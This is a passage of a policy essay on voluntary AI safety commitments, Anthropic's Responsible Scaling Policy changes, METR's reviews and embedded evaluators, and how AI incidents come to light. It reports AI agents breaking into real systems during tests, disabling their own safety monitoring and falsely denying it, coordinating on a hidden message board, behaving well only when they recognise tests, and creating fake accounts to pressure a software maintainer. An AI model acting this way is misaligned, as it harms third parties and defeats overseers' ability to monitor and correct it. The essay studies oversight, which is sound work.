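Banks and listed companies use a similar arrangement of controls, internal audit, external audit and a board committee to prevent fraud, so it is a sensible design to borrow. It might have helped at OpenAI, where an internal team spotted the agents' message board in May but the warning didn't reach the right people. A board committee that received such reports directly could have acted on them.

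Financial auditors, though, check accounts against standards that someone other than the company wrote, and a company that lies to them can face prosecution. The accord has neither feature so far. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so she would gain from an accreditation rule, but the question is a good one. An AI company can choose its assessor, agree on what the assessor will examine, and pay for the work. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers makes the findings public.

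The commitments also set no point at which a company must stop training. The first layer covers all frontier training and requires companies to monitor for problems and fix them. A company could discover that its newest model deceives its overseers, record the problem, start work on a fix and keep training.

The accord lists no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and promised to appoint someone to oversee it. A few days later, he named four officials to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force. The group has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan,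 2026).

After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that each of the six companies would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a plan for its technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance, in the words of a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, in January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, which the 2023 commitments did not make possible.

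| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model more capable than those of mid-2023 | A risk threshold that each company sets | Any training or deployment of frontier models |
| Duty | Test, share information, protect weights, report publicly | Publish a framework, and stop if risks exceed the threshold | Set up controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee |
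| Check | Outside experts and public reports | The published framework | An auditor the company hires |
| Cost of breach | None stated | None stated | None stated |

A company can face legal consequences for breaking a voluntary commitment even if the commitment states no penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a false public promise can count as deception. Investors can also sue over false statements. These threats work best when a company has plainly broken a specific promise. If a company only said it would "aim to" hold a meeting, it's hard to prove that it didn't try.

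### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 was the most specific promise any frontier company had made. It used what the company calls if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training or delay release until they were. Anthropic named the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

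The trigger was a test result, and the duty was to stop. The check was partly internal. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw compliance, and changes to the policy needed board approval in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The penalty was the embarrassment of breaking a promise the company had advertised.

Anthropic kept part of this promise, though doing so was a real burden. In May 2025 it applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had passed the threshold. This required tighter security around the model's weights and new *classifiers*, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material useful for chemical or biological weapons.

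But Anthropic had also been loosening the policy, turning an emergency exception into a competitive one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a study by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, describes the change, which was made in a footnote. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

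In May 2025, about a week before Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it required less protection against theft by insiders with access to the systems handling the weights. The change may have been reasonable, since such insiders are very hard to stop. But it exposed a weakness in voluntary commitments that *K* < *p* × *L* leaves out. A company that finds a promise too burdensome can amend it instead of breaking it, and an amendment made with the proper approvals harms the company much less than a breach.

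On February 24, 2026, Anthropic amended the central promise. Version 3.0 of the RSP dropped the language that had committed it to pause.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is short, and its most concrete item is to keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that pass the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The more ambitious measures are in the industry list, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights, which Anthropic had previously required of itself at higher capability levels.

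Anthropic's policy on AI research shows how a company can keep a threshold for action but require less of itself once a model reaches it. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 drops that threshold but keeps another, which a model reaches when it can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress in AI into one. Anthropic must then pursue the relevant goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The affirmative case is now a recommendation to the industry.

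The Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. Anthropic describes them as ambitious goals, not hard commitments. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Another is to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with rules that get stricter as risk rises.

The larger innovation is the *Risk Report*, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It assesses the overall risk from the company's models, including those used only internally if they add significantly to that risk, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. If the decision rests partly on the argument that rivals are already creating the same danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Employees with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted report and flag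 possible violations anonymously.

Anthropic's commitments require only limited outside review. An independent expert must examine a report only if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable", roughly meaning that it could replace or greatly speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect the balance of power between states. An outsider also checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will mostly be assessing itself, since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They reject the excuse that no suitable reviewing organisations exist, because a firm promise to use them would help to create some.

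The versions differ most in how they treat a company whose safeguards aren't ready and whose rivals don't wait:

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause | Pause | No promise to pause |
| What rivals must do before Anthropic may do less | Create an extreme emergency | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Nothing, for measures now listed as industry recommendations |

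Anthropic has since made other promises outside this framework, including one in September to host embedded evaluators and another to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors.

### Anthropic's reasons and the argument about trust

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an unusually frank post about what had gone wrong. The company had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could show the evidence to governments and rivals, who would then act too. In practice, it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such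 studies finish.

A promise with an uncertain trigger also creates a bad incentive, as Williams and Freund explain. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means paying for enormous safeguards or halting, the people who make the declaration have a reason to find that it hasn't. Anthropic's caution in May 2025 is evidence that they don't always give in to this incentive, but ASL-3 was affordable and the next levels might not have been. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which says the highest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

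The company could have defined its higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but says it preferred to admit the problem. Its other main argument, a familiar one for taking part in the race, is that a company that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful developers.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but they came to agree with it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise's wording and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that each extra risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was the best option. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

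Williams and Freund nonetheless identify a real loss. Halting because its own policy requires it would be expensive for a company, which would make the halt a credible signal that the danger is serious and might move governments to act. Concluding in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptable, then defending the decision to go ahead, won't have the same effect. And if no company can afford to act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for laws that bind everyone. Williams and Freund find its lobbying weaker than its own reasoning requires.

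Some people were angrier about what they had been led to believe. In a passage that Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic had called the RSP "a public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Evan Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, published an essay in October 2023 called *RSPs are pauses done right*. A reader of either would reasonably have thought that Anthropic had bound itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls what the company gave up "implied unilateral commitments" and accepts that this was the biggest change. Others insist that the commitments were more than implied.

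Anthropic has a case that the document permitted what it did, because the escape clause was in the footnotes. But the critics have the stronger argument about what the company let people believe. Williams and Freund, who are sympathetic to the new policy, agree that many readers took the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The early investors whom Carlsmith described seem to have made a similar mistake. In both cases the company got some of the benefit of a firm promise (trust, recruits, a reputation for restraint), but the promise later turned out to be weaker.

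### Promises that depend on rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote escape clauses into their commitments. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. It presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is better drafted because outsiders would at least learn that the company had used it.

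Conditions like these are defensible. In a stag hunt, a player should hold back only if the others do, so a promise to hold back regardless would be foolish if they might not. But the effect of a conditional promise depends heavily on where the companies start. If two companies with strong safeguards each promise to keep them unless the other drops them, neither has a reason to change. If two companies with weak safeguards each promise to adopt strong ones once the other has, each waits for the other, and both can keep weak safeguards forever without breaking a promise.

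Version 3.0 moved Anthropic from something like the first arrangement towards the second. As Williams and Freund describe it, the old policy started from a high level of protection that the company could lower if competitors didn't match it. The new one starts lower, and Anthropic will go higher if the others do or if it has a clear lead. But Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are demonstrably more effective, provided the cost is comparable. If every company made that promise, one company's improvement would spread to the rest, though one of them would still have to improve first.

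### How well companies have kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by then, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. They relied only on what each company had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%. These figures measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero. Security teams have some reason to withhold those details, but a promise to protect the weights is of little use to the public if the public has to trust that the company is keeping it. Some signers, such as Adobe and Palantir, aren't frontier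 companies, which makes the 53% a poor guide to OpenAI or Google.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades companies on safety more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts reviewed evidence on 35 indicators in six areas and gave US-style letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of AI at or beyond human level, though several were openly trying to build such AI.

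The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and chose the experts, so the letter grades are informed opinions. The ranking is harder to dismiss. Both exercises put companies that talk a lot about catastrophic risk near the top, which is some evidence that the talk isn't empty. Both also found wide gaps between companies that had signed the same or similar promises, so the promises haven't held companies to a common standard.

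### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Older industries have tried to police themselves after disasters, and researchers have studied the results. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical companies feared the public would blame them all. In 1988 their trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities, and made participation a condition of membership.

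King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced pollution. They took the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. Their data covered 1987 to 1996, so they could track members and non-members from before the programme started. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members and estimated that participation had raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%.

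In its early years Responsible Care had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalty for members that lagged. In the inequality, this means *p* was low and *L* was close to zero. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation while others did the cleaning up. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, even in an industry under strong pressure from its peers and the public.

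The nuclear industry's experience was much better. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO, Joseph Rees explains that the companies cooperated because another bad accident anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country, so each company depended on the competence of its least careful peer.

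The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent teams of experienced engineers into each plant to watch people work and rate the plant. It kept the ratings from the public but disclosed them at an annual meeting of chief executives, so the heads of badly run plants had to face the heads of good ones. The industry's mutual insurer also took INPO's judgments into account. Annual unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

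Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, without much success. In 1987 the Commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left. Rees argues that INPO had influence largely because a plant that ignored its private warnings risked a public order from the Commission.

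The frontier companies are also exposed to each other's failures to some extent, as one company's rogue agents led to an accord that five others signed. But the chemical companies were in that position after Bhopal, and it wasn't enough. INPO also had expert inspectors working to common standards, peers who saw the results, and a regulator that could close a plant. The accord might supply some of the inspection, if the auditors are good and the companies' regular meetings on best practice produce real standards. No American authority now backs the accord as the Commission backed INPO.

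INPO also had an easier job in one respect, because most American power companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly. A company in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a model's safety depends on how it was trained, which is their most valuable secret. They would therefore need an outside authority more than the nuclear operators did.

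### The case for promises anyway

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that a written promise changes what people expect of a company, gives its staff something to cite, and lets legislators copy a rule that somebody has already shown to be workable. They don't usually claim that these commitments bind companies tightly.

The copying is the best documented of these effects. Since Anthropic published the first RSP, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, by Williams and Freund's count. California and New York then passed laws requiring large developers to have such frameworks, and the European Union built its code of practice for advanced models on the same idea. Legislators probably wouldn't have written such detailed requirements in 2023, when no company had tried them and many people would have called them impossible.

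There is also good evidence that these commitments affect staff, though it comes from Anthropic. The company says the RSP made safeguards a condition of launching a model, which led its growing workforce to treat the ASL-3 classifiers as required work with a deadline. That may explain why Anthropic is keeping ASL-3 and replacing the vaguer levels above it with dated goals.

The evidence on reputational damage is weaker. Anthropic gave up its best-known promise in February 2026 and lost the trust of some people who follow AI safety closely. In November, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares. They may have cared about the promise but had other reasons to buy. Even so, a company deciding whether to drop an expensive commitment would conclude that investors would still buy its shares. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the new RSP as an excuse to weaken their own policies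 without adding the Roadmap or the Risk Reports.

Voluntary commitments can also take the place of laws. The accord leaves open whether its commitments should become law, stating that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Its signers and sponsors already interpret that differently. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the danger.

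President Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned some of that year's voluntary commitments into reporting duties, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The companies' promises remained in place, but Wang and colleagues' scores suggest that they had limited force on their own.

Since February, Anthropic has no longer promised to pause, yet in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No version of the RSP is known to have made it do that before. Perhaps a careful leader matters more than a careful document. But a rival can't plan around another company's good intentions. It needs to know in advance when that company will stop, and be able to verify that it has.

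## What outsiders can find out about the companies

The companies hold most of what a rival or a government would need to check. They have their unreleased models, the records of what those models did, and most of the specialists who could interpret either. In mid-July 2026, for example, Anthropic's most capable model was one it called "Model 2" and used only internally. It was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, so anyone who judged Anthropic by the models they had heard of would have slightly underestimated what it had.

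Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but for almost everything else they depend on what a company notices, writes down and agrees to show them.

### How a fact about risk gets out

During a hacking test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems. The public learned of it in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the test and mistakenly connected it to the open internet, while the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access.

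Anthropic doesn't seem to have noticed the January break-in at the time. Months later it had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of such tests, found three break-ins, and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, including a record of the January break-in. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An incident can therefore go unnoticed even inside the company, and in this case an outsider's request for records helped staff find it.

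Staff next have to decide how much a known fact matters and put it in a report. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. It disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that nobody there had spotted earlier (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's policy treats these filters against chemical and biological weapons as essential, so the company had been wrong about its own protections for most of a year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other failures that Anthropic revealed, including unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic would have left these failures out if it had only wanted to look good.

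Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges that the company's tests are limited because models may recognise them more often than the company believes. If a model recognises the tests and behaves well only during them, no one will have bad results to report.

Lawmakers mostly hear about incidents from the companies themselves. Anthropic wrote to Congress that Claude's break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back and that Amodei accepted it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems but not why it attacked them, which is what a legislator would have wanted to know.

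### METR's reviews of the risk reports

An outside reviewer can catch some of these losses. METR has reviewed parts of both Anthropic Risk Reports and repeatedly agreed with the company's conclusion while criticising its argument for it.

In May, METR (2026) published its objections to the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. It also knew from its own 2025 experiment how poorly people judge AI's effect on their work. Experienced programmers had believed AI was making them about 20% faster when it was making them 19% slower. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

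*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) considers whether Anthropic's models might do catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

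If a model is judged safe because it is weak, each stronger model needs a new safety argument, and METR's own measurements suggest that stronger models are arriving quickly.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions favoured Anthropic, and readers of the public version had no way to discover that. Companies cut details for many good reasons, and the cuts don't always favour them.

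### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR found a similar problem in what Anthropic had published about the speed of its research. In August the company said publicly that AI was making this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, though it might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

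The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's safety policy had set a threshold at two years of progress in one year, so a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was still some distance below it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Five days later, in an amended share filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that the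 outside review had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to make the announcement anyway.

In its longer assessment of the same question, also published on November 5, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from this assessment, telling METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, conceded in a post quoted by Brinsa that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

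People who fear a race should take this reason for withholding details seriously. A detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would show its rivals how to do the same. Evaluators can also leak information. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company trying to protect its lead or hide something embarrassing would give the same explanation. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

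An accountant can certify a company's books in private because the profession agrees on what correct books look like. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that nobody has such standards for loss of control over AI. Companies don't make claims precise enough to verify, and when a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or just better at the test. Until researchers settle these questions, an auditor's approval is mostly the auditor's opinion. In her view, more people need to see the evidence and argue about it, which is also how standards would develop.

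Her argument is strongest for evidence about how models behave, much of which would be of little use to a competitor. It is weaker for details of how Anthropic trains them.

### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company to narrow the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and those still in training.

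Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun this work at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of METR's staff received desks and company equipment. METR's earlier work for Anthropic had been on quite different terms:

| | Misalignment review | Research speed assessment | Embedded team |
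|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published October 20 | Published November 5 | Announced October 15 |
| What METR could see | The internal Risk Report | Internal data, and about 15 interviews with staff | Employee-like access |
| What Anthropic could do to the findings | Veto or redact them | Redact non-public information | Require some redactions, but not veto |

The formal terms of the reviews were a poor guide to what the public got to see. Anthropic could have suppressed the October review but removed nothing from it. It cut most of the best evidence from the November assessment, over which it had less power, probably because the November team had seen far more that was worth hiding. If so, the public will have to take an embedded team's conclusions largely on trust even when the company has no veto, because such a team will see even more.

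The access was also narrower than "employee-like" might suggest, at least before October. For the research speed assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or a little more than half a year of one person's work.

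METR took no payment from Anthropic for that assessment, only free use of its models. Donors fund METR's work, and in the six months to August 2026 they promised it about $71 million. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it, but Anthropic chooses them. The other evaluators so far are SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture meets Anthropic's standard for independence less clearly, because part of its income comes from helping clients adopt Claude. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Large accounting firms have the same conflict when they sell advice to companies they audit, and regulators restrict such sales.

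OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR has also attacked the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, to test how well the monitoring works. Each of these inquiries addressed particular questions. The White House timetable also requires OpenAI to hire an external auditor by the end of December, but the accord lets the company decide how much the auditor will see.

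Hidden progress makes it harder for rival companies to trust each other's restraint. An evaluator that visits several companies, unlike a single company's auditor, might reassure them all if it could tell each of them enough about the others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed, in one exercise, the chance that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would slip out of those companies' control. With a few noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions.

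### What bank examiners can do

Amodei compared the proposal to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. In the United States, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work inside the largest banks. The comparison omits the examiners' independence and legal powers, which are the most useful part of the example. Banks pay fees towards their supervision but can't choose or dismiss the examiners. Examiners have a legal right to see the books, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices, fine it, or remove its executives.

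No embedded evaluator can stop a company's work. If METR's team discovered that Anthropic was training something dangerous, it could tell the company's leaders and, within the limits on redaction, the public, but it couldn't stop the training run. The company could also end the arrangement, although doing so just after a bad report would look terrible, which gives the evaluator some protection.

Legal powers over a company don't help if nobody uses them. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors failed to see how vulnerable the bank was and didn't do enough to make it fix the problems they did see. An evaluator who can only publish findings needs someone else to act on them.

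### How incidents become public

OpenAI publishes cases in which its agents misbehave. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) put the total at 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June. Many companies in any industry would admit to fewer. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them appears less safe than one that does neither, which gives companies a reason not to look or publish. It also makes the number of disclosures a poor way to compare companies' safety.

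In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor and called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A government that doesn't know about a breach can't look for damage, close the hole or warn anyone. The public summary of an old incident is useful to researchers, but the system's owner needed to be told directly in June. It also matters when OpenAI found out. If it learned in June, it kept a government waiting for about three months. If it learned in September, its agents can break into a national health portal without the company noticing for that long, which is arguably worse.

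Disclosure also depends on the monitoring that records incidents, and AI agents can interfere with that monitoring. On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside, can estimate how many other cases it has missed.

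### Government testers

Governments could avoid some of this dependence by testing models themselves, and two have built institutes to do it. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It began with about $10 million from Congress, about a seventh of what donors promised METR in half a year.

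In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The institutes said they had limited time and resources. Neither institute was set up with the power to demand a model, inspect a training run or block a release. They can measure what a model can do, advise ministers and officials, and publish.

The British institute has shown that this can be valuable. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a standard hacking exercise, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of the 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.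 The institute, which says no harm resulted, published a report on August 4, within five weeks of the test, and did not need any company to consent to a risk report first.

The institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is more informative than a count of incidents because it weakens the excuse that Claude thought everything was simulated.

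But the same episode also shows how hard this testing is. The institute, a government tester, had left internet access on, as it then did routinely, with the model's usual safeguards against hacking turned off, so it exposed strangers to the behaviour it was looking for. It has since changed that practice. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but were also more likely to say they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret. A tester who receives a nearly finished model also learns little about how its training went, or about a stronger model the company is keeping for its own researchers.

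### Is an evaluator with access still independent?

Three days after Amodei announced his proposal, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not restrain Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Professional rules would bar an accountant from auditing a former partner or housemate. Gyges thinks the proposal is so inadequate that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

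Friendship between reviewers and company staff is a reasonable worry because it can soften a judgment without anyone noticing, but a shared outlook may matter more. People at METR and Anthropic have read the same arguments about misalignment for years, and a reviewer who shares the company's assumptions could overlook the same dangers. METR has also acknowledged that its review practices wouldn't be robust against a developer trying to game them.

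However, the reviewer's published record doesn't suggest that it is protecting Anthropic. Within three weeks in the autumn of 2026, it called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate, reported that the company's monitoring looked weaker in private than in public, and found that the company had understated the speed of its research. For much of that period, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

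Outsiders without access have judged the facts less accurately. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed independent researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR, which had inside access, estimated about two. The internal models showed that the pace had changed substantially, but someone who looked only at the models Anthropic had released could still argue that it hardly had. The January break-in also came to light because a company was preparing records for a visitor.

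The reply to Gyges therefore succeeds only in part. METR's access has produced information that a more distant critic couldn't have obtained, and its social ties haven't visibly suppressed the bad news. But METR needs the companies' permission and has no authority to compel disclosure. A company with something serious to hide could decline a request, redact the answer or choose a more agreeable evaluator. Anthropic's good behaviour so far is weak evidence about what a less willing company would do.

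Governments could use their legal powers to obtain this information without making trade secrets public. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that members should ask for the unredacted assessment and anything else the company knows. A committee can read documents in confidence, as bank regulators do, and compel witnesses to explain them under oath. Lawmakers would then no longer have to rely on a company's letters, and rivals would not learn how to develop AI faster.

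## How companies shape the rules that govern them

Congress could require the companies to disclose what they know and make their promises legally binding, but the companies would have helped write those rules. They lobby legislators, fund election campaigns, hire former officials and supply much of the expertise that lawmakers rely on. Some of this is unavoidable, since writing good rules about training frontier models requires talking to people who train them. Critics fear that this influence leads to *regulatory capture*, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public.

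### What counts as capture

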